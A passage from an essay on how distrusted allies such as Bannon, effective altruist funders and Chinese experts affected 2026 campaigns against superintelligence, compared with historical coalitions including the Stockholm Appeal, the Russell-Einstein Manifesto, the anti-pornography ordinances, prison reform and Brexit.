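Schachtel also used FLI's signatory list. He wrote that the organisers had persuaded Bannon and Beck to sign "the founding document", by which he apparently meant the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a text from a different organisation. Conservative readers tend to trust both men, so he had to explain why they'd signed. He said their worries were probably genuine but the organisers had "harvested" them. One reader blamed Beck anyway, commenting "shame on Beck for falling for this trap". This is a direct example of effective altruism's reputation affecting a conservative signatory's, though a single comment shows little about conservatives in general.

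Part of Schachtel's charge is true. CAIS employees founded Humans First, and CAIS had taken a lot of effective altruist money. Organisers told reporters about CAIS's role when asked, but Schachtel said the group's website didn't name the founders, which let him present their names as a discovery.

The censorship charge is much weaker. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from 11 companies and their largest investors, which has no bearing on what a chatbot may say. The list included Anthropic, in which Moskovitz has invested, so the pledge would seem to work against his interests. Humans First did support regulation in Florida, a bill requiring a parent's permission before children could open accounts with chatbot companions, but DeSantis had proposed it, so effective altruists did not need to persuade him to support it.

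Even so, the attack quickly led people to distance themselves from effective altruism. CAIS wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", which was surprising given who had funded CAIS. Allen told NBC News that nobody had "head-hunted and stooged" him.

#### The relaunch

A month after the New York meeting, Humans First became an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said the mixed group had been a great idea in theory, but that the left and right work and talk too differently. She told Transformer that members of a movement need to trust its leaders, which is difficult when half of them supported Trump and half supported Harris.

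Her explanation is plausible, but the timing suggests it is incomplete. Transformer found that the criticism was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington, yet seemed to have played a significant role in the relaunch. Several critics had influence with Trump, who tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Probably both accounts are right, and the attack made an existing trust problem too damaging for a group that hoped to influence the president.

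Kremer also denied the funding charge. She said that Moskovitz hadn't given money to CAIS for several years, that Humans First was already separate when she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". No evidence has emerged that he paid the group directly. But Humans First had not repaid the CAIS loan by August, and Kremer wouldn't tell Transformer how large it was. Her denial therefore doesn't settle whether some of his money reached the group through CAIS.

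The attacks continued after Humans First became a conservative group. On 18 May, the day the group released a letter to Trump from Bannon and other supporters, the Washington Examiner asked whether Kremer might be the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of an effective altruist campaign. It cited a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a pro-Trump advocacy group, that the effective altruism movement had spent $5.9 billion over six years. That figure includes grantmaking and political causes in general. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health gets much more of the movement's money than AI. Most of the $5.9 billion therefore probably had nothing to do with AI.

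The charges became broader over the summer, when Humans First turned to protests against data centres:

- In June, a researcher at a conservative watchdog objected that the group used a progressive fundraising platform. The investor Marc Andreessen called this "concerning".
- In July, Curtis (2026), in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*, made the accusation in her headline for the conservative site Townhall.
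- In August, Kresak (2026), in *Meet the activists opposing data centers, some have Marxist ties*, connected opponents of data centres with Marxists and the Chinese Communist Party.

One Republican consultant claimed, apparently wrongly, that protesters in Humans First's photographs were AI-generated. By then conservative outlets were disavowing the group, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), and a source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence at the White House. The group's origin also came up in ordinary news coverage, where a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald described Humans First as a spin-off from CAIS, "which has had effective altruism ties".

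Allen, who wanted to stay nonpartisan, left over the relaunch, and McCoy left while the progressive wing was becoming a separate organisation. Kremer's record worried some progressives. Before a July protest against a data centre in New Jersey, prospective participants emailed the local organiser, Renee Spaziani, to ask whether her conservative co-host stood for white nationalism and attacks on women's rights. The protest still drew more than 30 people with differing politics. Transformer found that, apart from those emails, the protesters knew little about Humans First except its name.

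Reputational spillover therefore ran in both directions. Kremer embarrassed progressives who wanted to stop a data centre, while CAIS and its donors embarrassed Kremer. An AI safety organisation that worries about Bannon harming its reputation should also consider how its funders will affect his.

In response, Kremer (2026) wrote in the Washington Times that "Big AI billionaires" needed to learn that her movement wasn't for sale, and she later accused her critics in turn of taking the companies' money. Some of them did have industry ties. For example, Nathan Leamer, who compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, helps lead the advocacy arm of a super PAC that Andreessen's firm and an OpenAI co-founder support.

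She also kept campaigning, and when Trump signed a pared-back order on AI oversight, she claimed it as a win, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*. In September the group began a 35-stop bus tour against data centres. Talcott (2026) expected the tour to complicate tight races for Republican candidates (*Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*). The attacks probably helped split a mixed coalition in two, but the conservative half became more active afterwards.

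### From one group to a whole movement

In September 2026, just after several AI leaders called for slower development, the administration extended the charge from Humans First to effective altruism in general. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and that Sacks described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) covered the online side of this effort. Trump's allies also tried to make Anthropic's chief executive the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

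These attacks reached large outlets. The New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult", and a White House memo accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", mocking its interest in animal welfare. The assembly took place in the same week as the Defense Department's post, but Bannon was of little use to the administration as a target because his audience is Trump's base. Effective altruists are easier for Republicans to attack. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of them leaned left, and describes the attacks as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it produces legislation.

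Left-wing magazines attacked the same movement for nearly the opposite reason. *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, The Nation, 2026) argued that the movement's excesses were far worse than the AI doomerism Trump complained about. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, The New Republic, 2026) said Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. These donors therefore have critics on both sides, who see them as either a left-wing plot or an excuse for billionaires. That may make them more of a liability to a cross-ideological statement than Bannon, whose critics are mostly on one side.

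It is less clear that the campaign changed anyone's opinion of AI. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, the poll can't show that the attacks backfired, but it does suggest that they failed to make that worry disreputable.

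The movement's leaders were upbeat. Robinson told AFP, whose report eNCA carried, that people were now curious about effective altruism. Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, pointed to majority support among people familiar with its ideas. But Singer, a philosopher, helped launch the movement, and people familiar with its ideas are likely to be more sympathetic than average. The attacks did give prominent people a reason to keep their distance. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom eNCA describes as a key figure in the movement's early days, now denies any link with it.

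### Sanders and the Chinese experts

Conservatives had already used a guest list against Sanders in April 2026, when he held a panel at the Capitol on international cooperation and existential risk from AI. The planned speakers included Max Tegmark and two Chinese experts: Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who chairs a government-backed committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

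Fox News and the Daily Wire published their criticism before the event, so it had to be about the guests rather than anything they said there. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, complained that Sanders wanted to give China "a seat at the table" in deciding American policy. Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, in the Daily Wire, quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back.

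Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more measured. He respected Sanders's concerns but thought them overstated, and said Americans should discuss child safety, community impact and job losses without partnering with the Chinese Communist Party. He has a point about those subjects, since Congress can deal with them alone. But Sanders also wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, which is hard to explore without talking to Chinese experts. Critics who object to any such conversation are in effect objecting to the treaty, and should argue against it directly. A fairer criticism would be that advisers so close to the Chinese government can't easily contradict it, so their agreement is limited evidence of what Beijing would accept.

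Fox News also brought up a separate proposal, Sanders's bill for a moratorium on new data centres. It quoted Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, who had called the moratorium "idiocy" that would give China an edge. Warner was objecting to the bill, not the panel, but quoting him alongside the mention of the Chinese guests could give readers the impression that Sanders had got the idea from Beijing.

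The criticism reached a very large conservative audience but doesn't seem to have changed Sanders's position. He was still calling for a treaty at the assembly five months later. Bannon, a much harsher critic of the Chinese Communist Party than Sanders, appeared there with him despite the criticism.

### The letters of 2023

AI statements attracted this kind of attack well before Bannon signed one. Musk was the most famous signatory of FLI's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months. He incorporated a new AI company the same month, so critics suspected he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up.

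Musk launched xAI that July, which made the suspicion of self-interest look reasonable. The other signatories had no such motive. Musk's possible self-interest gave people who disliked the letter an easy reason to dismiss it, even though it didn't make a pause a worse idea.

Some of the letter's critics focused more on its content. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other AI ethics researchers argued that it distracted from existing harms, such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also linked FLI to longtermism, a view popular among effective altruists that gives great weight to the distant future. So effective altruism was already a liability on the left three years before the Defense Department took issue with it.

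CAIS published an even shorter statement in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed, along with Hinton and Bengio. Although a warning from executives about their own products looks like an unexpected endorsement, critics replied that it served the companies' interests by advertising how powerful the products were and encouraging rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford. Spitfire News repeated a version of this in 2026, recalling earlier claims that CAIS and similar groups were a "smokescreen" for the largest companies. CAIS has disputed those claims.

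FLI may have learned from criticism of the 2023 lists. In October 2025 it still invited the major developers' chief executives to sign, but a few months later it kept industry leaders out of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Emilia Javorsky, an FLI director, called this "a very deliberate design choice", according to AIChief, which relayed a report by The Verge. Her stated reason was that large companies tend to dominate AI conferences through their size and money. Even if the criticism played no part in the decision, excluding industry leaders removed the names that had caused the most suspicion in 2023.

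### Which names make an attack stick

| Target | Name or funder that critics chose | Purpose they alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Elon Musk | To hold back rivals while he caught up |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Heads of AI companies | To advertise their products and shape regulation |
| Humans First, March 2026 | CAIS and effective altruist donors | To sell censorship to conservatives |
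| Sanders's panel, April 2026 | Xue Lan and Zeng Yi | To help China catch up |
| Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026 | Bannon, Kremer and FLI's donors | To legitimise the far right and weaken opposition to Trump |

Opponents can attack any list this way. Even if an organiser left out broadcasters, billionaires, executives and foreigners, critics could still attack the organiser's funders, much as critics of Cold War peace petitions pointed to the Communists behind them. But some attacks in the table did much more damage than others.

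An attack on a statement is easy to believe when a signatory has money at stake. Musk and the executives stood to gain or lose from AI regulation, so critics could point to an obvious motive. Bannon doesn't run an AI company, so although his critics on the left can object to his presence, they have difficulty explaining what he would get out of a ban on superintelligence apart from attention and respectability.

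An organiser can also take an embarrassing signatory's name off a web page the same day, but Humans First couldn't change who had founded it or lent it money, which is probably why the relaunch failed to satisfy its critics. Critics could also present its founders as a secret. They couldn't do that with Bannon's support, because FLI had advertised it.

Critics are most likely to change a target's conduct when they can turn people it needs against it. Sacks could damage Humans First because it wanted to influence Trump, and Sacks had access to him. Sacks didn't always need a signatory list to sway Trump. Fortune (2026) reported that in May he, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against an order on voluntary testing of AI models, and that Trump backed off. By contrast, Sanders has little need for Fox News viewers, and the World Socialist Web Site has no power over the unions it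 criticised.

By the same reasoning, FLI has less to fear from outside critics than from a union leader or Democratic senator in its coalition who might threaten to leave unless Bannon is removed. No such ultimatum has become public.

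## Earlier campaigns with unlikely allies

The campaign against superintelligence is still under way, so it is too early to say whether its unlikely allies have helped or harmed it. Older campaigns with the same problem have ended, and historians have studied some of them closely. Four are useful comparisons: the peace petitions of the 1950s, the fight against pornography in American cities in the 1980s, US prison reform, and the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In each, campaigners had to decide how closely to associate with an ally whom much of their audience distrusted.

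### The Stockholm Appeal

In March 1950 a committee of the Soviet-aligned peace movement met in Stockholm and published an appeal against atomic weapons. Its signatories demanded a ban enforced by strict international control, and wanted any government that used the weapons first to be treated as a war criminal. The main organiser was Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a Nobel Prize-winning French nuclear physicist and a member of the French Communist Party. He became president of the World Peace Council when the movement founded it that November.

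The petition was worded mildly enough for almost anyone to sign. Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, notes that it avoided attacks on capitalism and attracted more than a million signatures in Britain, where the Communist Party was weak. The worldwide total was supposedly 273 million, but that figure means very little because it included the entire adult population of the Soviet Union. In Poland, the committee that collected signatures had branches at every level of the state administration and even in residential committees, according to Przystanek Historia's *Warsaw event of the communists of the world*, so refusing can't have been easy.

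The distrusted ally in the Stockholm Appeal was the organiser itself, and the connection was obvious. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, called the appeal a "propaganda trick". In France, an anti-communist group played on the appeal's French name, *L'Appel de Stockholm*, with a poster of *La Pelle de Stockholm*, a Stockholm spade digging graves for the countries of Eastern Europe. The House Un-American Activities Committee, which investigated suspected communists, devoted separate sections of its report *Communist "Peace" Offensive* to the Americans who had gone to Stockholm and to the petition campaign in the US. According to Progressive Geographies' *The Stockholm Appeal against Atomic Weapons* (2026), Joliot-Curie lost his position on the French Atomic Energy Commission soon afterwards because of his politics, though he kept his university chair.

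Much of the criticism was fair. The thesis *Conspiracy of peace* examines how far the Soviet Peace Committee depended on decisions by the party's Central Committee. A ban on atomic weapons would also have suited the Soviet Union, which had larger armies than the West but had tested its first atomic bomb only the previous August. Western governments wanted inspections in place before anyone disarmed, and they could have raised the same objection if Quakers had proposed the ban.

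The attack on the appeal's American supporters is much harder to defend. W. E. B. Du Bois, the country's most prominent black intellectual, chaired the Peace Information Center, a small group that circulated the appeal from April to October 1950. The Justice Department told the group to register as the agent of a foreign power. Its leaders refused, and a grand jury indicted them for failing to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Holtzoff, 1951, *United States v. Peace Information Center*). This was a paperwork offence, but at the height of the Cold War the charge implied that they worked for Moscow.

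That November, Judge Matthew McGuire acquitted Du Bois and four co-defendants as soon as the prosecution had finished, without sending the case to the jury. The left-wing National Guardian's *DuBois and 4 go free; judge throws charges out* (1951) was jubilant, unsurprisingly, since the paper's general manager had belonged to the Center. But by then the Center had been closed for a year. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation that Du Bois had helped to found, had declined to issue a statement supporting him, and the government kept his passport for years afterwards. FARA.us' *A Look Back*, by lawyers who specialise in the act, cites the trial as an example of how an investigation can damage reputations and organisations even without a conviction.

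One of the prosecution's main witnesses was O. John Rogge, a liberal lawyer who had been a vice-president of the international peace committee. Deery's *'A Divided Soul'?* describes how Rogge tried to use the movement to criticise both superpowers. In Paris in 1949, delegates hissed when he said the Soviet Union shared the blame for world tension. He broke openly with the movement in Warsaw the next year. His former allies later reviled him for testifying against Du Bois, who called him "Rogge the Rat". Both men lost friends over their relations with the communists, Du Bois because he stayed close to them and Rogge because he left. Deery concludes that the early Cold War left no room for people who wanted dialogue between East and West.

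Cold War tension may have contributed to the appeal's failure in the West, along with Soviet sponsorship. The Korean War began three months after the Stockholm meeting, and Bone, following the historian Lawrence Wittner, says that Cold War tension turned much of the earlier fear of the bomb into support for the Western alliance. An independent petition would probably also have struggled in America in the summer of 1950, though it would have been much less likely to end in an indictment.

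### Joliot-Curie signs again

Five years later Joliot-Curie signed another statement about nuclear weapons, which was much better received. The philosopher Bertrand Russell launched it in London on 9 July 1955. Physics Today's *Russell-Einstein manifesto* lists the eleven signatories, who included Albert Einstein, the American chemist Linus Pauling and the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, the only one who lived in the eastern bloc.

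The Russell-Einstein Manifesto grew out of a letter that Joliot-Curie wrote to Russell after hearing one of his broadcasts. Russell told Time that he especially appreciated the letter because Joliot-Curie was "a noted Communist". He wanted to show that scientists could agree across the political divide, so he needed signatories from both sides. Einstein, whom he approached next, thought they could include people like Joliot-Curie as long as others from the opposite camp offset them.

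When an admirer suggested getting help from the Communist Party and its newspaper, Russell replied that he first wanted to secure non-Communist support so that the campaign wouldn't look like a Communist move. He also told a British-Soviet friendship society that he would attend a meeting against going to war with Franco's Spain, but not one meant to make people think well of Franco, and that he felt the same about the Soviet government.

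Russell had criticised the Soviet regime since 1920, and Bone thinks this record gave him useful protection against attacks from the right, much like what Loury calls natural cover. Lord Boyd Orr, a fellow peace campaigner, still worried about Russell's appearance that October at a meeting sponsored by a pro-Soviet committee. Russell answered that the Communists would be using him no more than he was using them, and he told the audience that he opposed Communism.

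Russell did make concessions to Joliot-Curie. He doubted that an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons would do much good, because he expected countries to build them again once a war started. But he added a paragraph welcoming such an agreement as a first step, and admitted privately that he had done so to conciliate Communist opinion. The American geneticist Hermann Muller signed only after Russell let him state his reservations in a footnote. Joliot-Curie kept asking for changes until the eve of publication, but by then Einstein had died after signing, and Russell couldn't alter the substance without losing the most famous name on the list.

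#### The people who refused

Russell's letters contradict his statement to reporters that none of the replies he received had been unsympathetic. The American chemist Harold Urey disliked some of the people on the list, and objected to Communists from democratic countries more than to those from communist ones. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn complained that the eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had helped discover nuclear fission, wrote that joining so many Communists would harm a declaration he was already planning with the physicist Max Born. Russell had sent the draft to eighteen people, including Einstein, so these three refusals were a substantial loss.

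Born and Hahn issued their declaration from the island of Mainau in Lake Constance six days after Russell's, and the two were similar in spirit. Its eighteen sponsors were all Nobel laureates with a western orientation. Communists were left out partly because Infeld told Born that an initiative from western scholars alone would matter most. Born and Russell each signed both texts, though Russell regretted the absence of Communists from the Mainau text.

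The Mainau list grew to 52 laureates, but Russell's shorter, riskier list had the larger legacy. According to History News Network, the press was sceptical at first and then mostly favourable, partly because of the news that Einstein had endorsed the manifesto shortly before he died. Two years later the manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, named after the Nova Scotia village where scientists from both blocs met to discuss nuclear weapons. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts 22 participants, including three Soviet, one Chinese and one Polish.

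The organisers tried to keep Pugwash from looking like a Communist front. Russell left Eric Burhop, a physicist with close Communist contacts, off the list of official participants, although Burhop had done much of the preparation. According to Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the leaders were careful even with the word "peace" because of its Soviet associations, and invited western scientists with links to their governments. They also distanced themselves from their patron, Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist who tended to make pro-Soviet remarks. *Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* shows that the leaders wrote an official history that reduced his role to money and logistics. These efforts did not silence their critics in the West, but some historians credit Pugwash with a part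 in the test ban treaty of 1963, and it shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Joliot-Curie may have gone from a liability in 1950 to an asset in 1955 partly because the political situation had changed, and not only because he was now one signatory among eleven rather than an organiser. Stalin had died, the fighting in Korea had stopped, and an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in 1954 had frightened people far beyond the left. Bone thinks external events finally eased Russell's dilemma, rather than Russell's own tactics. After Khrushchev's revelations about Stalin and the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, the Communist peace groups lost members to new independent ones, and critics found it harder to call the whole movement pro-Soviet.

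### Feminists and religious conservatives against pornography

In 1983 the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted a city ordinance that defined pornography as a violation of women's civil rights and would have let women sue the people who made or sold it. Religious conservatives opposed pornography for quite different reasons, seeing it as an attack on marriage and the family. They liked the ordinance because a civil law might avoid the constitutional limits on prosecuting obscenity.

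Whittier (2014), in *Rethinking Coalitions*, used congressional hearings, court briefs and archives to study the relationship between anti-pornography feminists and conservatives. Many writers had called it a coalition, but she found no joint protests, no shared organisation and hardly any social ties. She calls such movements collaborative adversaries because they share one goal but oppose each other's wider aims. Unlike ordinary allies, they have to manage the risk that their own side may treat cooperation as betrayal.

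They managed it mainly by keeping apart. In Minneapolis, feminists campaigned for the ordinance and conservatives mostly stayed away. The only conservative who spoke for it before the city council, the head of a local decency group, later retracted his statement. In Indianapolis a few months later, Beulah Coughenour, an antifeminist Republican councilwoman, sponsored the ordinance, and groups such as the Moral Majority filled the seats for the vote, while local feminist groups took no part. MacKinnon helped with the wording and introduced the ordinance to the council, but otherwise worked so quietly that some councillors took her for a conservative.

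Coughenour was nervous about working with radical feminists and told a journalist it was "very dangerous". MacKinnon had more reason to worry, because other feminists criticised her for the collaboration and she repeatedly had to defend it while playing down how conservative Coughenour was. According to Public Seminar (2018), feminist opponents called MacKinnon and Dworkin censors, "anti-sex" and, worst of all in the Reagan years, conservatives.

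Many feminists would have opposed such a law even without Republican support, because they cared about free expression or feared that the authorities would use it against sexual minorities. Potter (2013) argues in *Taking Back Times Square* that historians have paid too much attention to the critics' charge of censorship. In her view, the activists were trying to change political society, not only to use state power as older campaigners against obscenity had done.

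The mayor of Minneapolis vetoed the ordinance, and the federal courts struck down the Indianapolis version. The First Amendment is enough to explain the court defeat, whoever the supporters were. The allies matter more for what happened next. Conservatives went back to zoning and obscenity law, which the feminists opposed, and the Justice Department stepped up its prosecutions. Between 1981 and 1991, religious conservative groups filed eleven briefs in Supreme Court cases on pornography, while antipornography feminists filed none.

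The feminists and the conservatives each had thirteen witnesses testify to Congress in those years. But twelve of the conservatives represented organisations, while only four of the feminists did, and the conservatives had friends in the White House and the Justice Department. The conservatives also borrowed feminist language about harm to women for a few years, especially while the feminist campaign was strongest, and then mostly dropped it. Whittier thinks the accusation of a coalition came more from the feminists' dealings with a conservative government than from contact with conservative groups. If she is right, the feminists suffered for an alliance that barely existed, and keeping their distance from the Moral Majority couldn't have protected them.

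The same two camps, feminists and conservatives, did better in 1994, when Congress passed the Violence Against Women Act. According to Smith College's *Prof. Whittier Uniting Foes Through Shared Goals*, they found common ground on domestic violence once politicians accepted it as a matter of criminal justice. Their alliances could therefore succeed, though this law also faced far less opposition among feminists.

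### Conservatives who vouched for prison reform

In the 1990s, a Republican politician who agreed with a liberal group like the American Civil Liberties Union about long prison sentences risked looking soft on crime. In 2018, however, the Senate passed the First Step Act by 87 votes to 12, and a Republican president signed it. The law shortened some federal sentences and gave prisoners new ways to earn earlier release.

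David Dagan and Steven Teles tried to explain the early part of this change in their 2016 book *Prison Break*. According to Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* (2016), they mostly credit relationships that Christian conservatives, leading Republicans, libertarian think tanks and donors built over about twenty years. The crucial step was what the Yale psychologist Dan Kahan calls identity vouching, in which a respected member of a camp assures the others that they can hold a position and still belong. They can then consider the arguments without feeling disloyal.

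Vouching differs from unexpected agreement between opponents because a conservative who vouches for reform doesn't need a liberal beside him, and may do better without one. Reason emphasises that the reformers kept their own principles and didn't repeat progressive arguments. They developed what Dagan and Teles call an "indigenous" critique of mass incarceration, one that conservatives could recognise as their own.

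The signatories of the campaign group Right on Crime were conservatives. One early signatory, Right on Crime notes, was Chuck Colson, a former Nixon aide who had gone to prison over Watergate and then founded a Christian ministry for prisoners. Edwin Meese also signed. He had been attorney general in the 1980s, when his commission on pornography heard from both feminists and conservatives, and it was hard to suspect him of being soft on crime.

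Conservatives were working openly with liberals by the time of the First Step Act. Van Jones, a former Obama adviser, campaigned for it with Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. Opponents such as the Republican senator Tom Cotton mostly criticized the law's contents, warning that it would release dangerous criminals. Cotton would have had trouble using the law's supporters against it, since they included Trump.

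It is less clear how much vouching contributed to the outcome. Violent crime had fallen by about half since the early 1990s, so voters had less reason to punish a politician for leniency. Prisons were also expensive, and states were short of money after the 2008 financial crisis. Either change might have persuaded many Republicans without any vouching, although both would have made them more willing to listen to someone like Colson.

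Some people close to the movement doubted that it would last. RealClearBooks' *Prison Break* (2016) describes a discussion that year in which Vikrant Reddy agreed with much of Teles's account but was unsure whether conservative elites could still bring about large political shifts. That July, Teles discussed how Trump's rise might end conservative reform in an interview with Frum (2016), *The Precarious New Republican Orthodoxy Crime*. The law that Trump signed suggests they were too pessimistic, at least about one bill. A simpler explanation also fits, in which Kushner persuaded Trump, Trump's endorsement gave Republicans enough political cover to vote for it, and the final vote owed rather little to twenty years of patient work.

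### Keeping Nigel Farage at a distance

Nigel Farage, the leader of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), was an awkward ally for the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum. He had spent his political career trying to get Britain out of the European Union and was the best-known supporter of leaving. Dominic Cummings, who ran Vote Leave, thought it would lose the referendum if Farage was too prominent.

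Two groups applied to be the official Leave campaign. According to the Jersey Evening Post, the winner would get £600,000 of public money, television broadcasts, a free mailshot and permission to spend up to £7 million. Vote Leave had the Conservatives Boris Johnson and Michael Gove as its leading figures, along with several Labour MPs. Farage supported the other group. According to International Business Times' *EU referendum*, the Electoral Commission chose Vote Leave because it represented supporters of leaving "to the greatest extent". Farage went on campaigning with the help of a separate group, Leave.EU.

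Remain campaigners used Nigel Farage to attack the Leave side. A week before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Farage unveiled a poster of a long queue of migrants under the words "Breaking Point". George Osborne, the chancellor and a leading Remain campaigner, compared it to propaganda from the 1930s. Michael Gove, who helped lead the separate Vote Leave campaign, said it had made him shudder. He could say this more easily because his own campaign had not produced the poster.

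Vote Leave kept Farage off its platform, but voters still associated him with leaving. In a YouGov poll that October, 82% correctly said that he had campaigned for Leave (What UK Thinks, *Which side do you think Nigel Farage campaigned for*, 2016). If keeping him at a distance helped, it was probably because it let voters support leaving without feeling that they were supporting Farage.

Cummings later claimed that Leave would have lost if Johnson hadn't kept Farage off television in the final days. According to HuffPost UK, he thought more exposure would have put at risk the 600,000 votes that decided the result. That figure is about right, since Leave won by 1.27 million votes and would have lost if 635,000 of its voters, just under 4%, had switched sides. A disliked politician could conceivably have had an effect of that size in a close race. But Cummings had an obvious interest in crediting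 his own strategy, and he had spent months fighting with Farage's allies. No voter study appears to have tested the claim directly.

The Herald gave nearly the opposite account just after the vote, calling Farage the real winner. It said his party had helped turn the referendum into a vote on immigration. Both accounts could be true if Farage won over some voters and repelled others, and the two campaigns reached different people. In that case, Leave needed him to campaign, but separately from the other campaign.

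Other explanations give him a smaller role. An LSE article on the campaign cites research showing that newspaper coverage leaned towards Leave, and an argument that Remain failed to make a positive case for Europe. Bolt (2025), in *Beyond the Meadows and Uplands*, finds that the Leave campaigns aimed their language and policies at low-paid workers. Cummings himself rejected the idea that any one big factor decided the result.

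### What recurs

The peace petitions had such different fates that they are best treated as two campaigns.

| Campaign | Distrusted ally | How visible the tie was | How opponents used it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Appeal | The Soviet-aligned organiser | Obvious | Called it propaganda and prosecuted American promoters | Millions of signatures, little effect on Western governments |
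| Russell–Einstein Manifesto | Joliot-Curie and other Communists | Open | Suspected a Communist front | Mostly good press, then Pugwash |
| Pornography ordinances | Each movement, in the eyes of the other's supporters | Mostly backstage | Feminist critics called the authors conservatives | A veto and a defeat in court |
| Prison reform | Liberals, in the eyes of Republicans | Open by 2018 | Mostly attacked the law's contents | First Step Act |
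| Brexit referendum | Farage | Known to 82% of the public | Attacked his migration poster | A narrow win for Leave |

The most suggestive pattern is that campaigns seem to have survived distrusted allies who took part but did not lead. Communists ran the Stockholm campaign, and conservatives ran the one in Indianapolis, where the feminists had the least control and the most to lose. By contrast, Russell's campaign, Right on Crime and Vote Leave each had leaders whom their most important audience was willing to trust.

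Several of the harshest attacks came from the campaigners' own side. Other feminists did the most damage to MacKinnon's reputation among feminists, and Rogge's worst critics were his old friends on the left. Prison reformers had less such trouble, perhaps because they had spent years getting respected conservatives to speak first.

Concealing or playing down controversial alliances did little to protect reputations. Catharine MacKinnon was criticized for working with conservatives on Indianapolis's anti-pornography ordinance, even though she kept her role quiet. Voters still associated Nigel Farage with Brexit, although the official Leave campaign kept him at a distance. Bertrand Russell was open about including Communists among the signatories of the 1955 Russell-Einstein Manifesto, and could explain why he wanted them.

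These patterns could easily be coincidences. Suppose someone compared five campaigns on twenty yes-or-no features that had no influence on the results, and each feature was as likely to be present as absent. There would be a 72% chance that at least one feature was present in every success and absent from every failure, or the reverse. A historian can think of many more than twenty features. It is also doubtful whether a manifesto that didn't stop the arms race should count as a success.

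These campaigns are also famous partly because of their odd alliances. Mixed coalitions that caused no trouble or fell apart early attract less attention, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often an awkward ally does harm. Whittier lists similar pairings on subjects from human trafficking to homeschooling, and expects studies of them to find different patterns.

The evidence that controversial allies deter individuals is stronger than the evidence that they change a campaign's result. Judging whether Leave would have lost if Farage had been on television more requires a lot of guesswork. But Hahn told Russell in writing that the Communists on the list were his reason for not signing, and Siegbahn and Urey gave similar reasons. All three were Nobel laureates whose names Russell had wanted.

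## Whether lawmakers respond to mixed coalitions

Only governments can prohibit superintelligence, so FLI's coalition eventually has to persuade politicians as well as the public. Political scientists have found that lawmakers often favour coalitions made up of different kinds of organisations. There is much less evidence that lawmakers favour coalitions of opposed parties, and hardly any about what happens when many people dislike one of the partners. In AI policy, Bannon probably helped defeat one measure in Congress, but his alliance with the left has yet to produce a law.

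### What a legislator looks for in a list

A voter who sees Bannon's name may only want to know whose side a proposal is on, but a legislator also has to work out who will reward or punish a vote. *Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz 2017), the dissertation behind a 2020 journal article, describes members of Congress as depending on many separate groups of voters, each with its own industry, cause or identity. A list of supporters shows a legislator which of these groups care about a bill.

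The list can also protect legislators from attacks by their own side. A Republican who votes to regulate AI companies may have to answer colleagues who call this a left-wing idea, and Bannon's support makes that charge harder to believe. Susan Rice's support doesn't help with this. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz suggests that this kind of protection may have mattered in 2017, when a wide range of organisations opposed the Republican bill to repeal Obama's health-care law and a few Republican senators voted against their party.

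A legislator can therefore dislike Bannon and still find his signature useful. But *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that legislators and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of studying its claims. If so, a signatory they consider dishonest could do some harm even when no voter has noticed the name.

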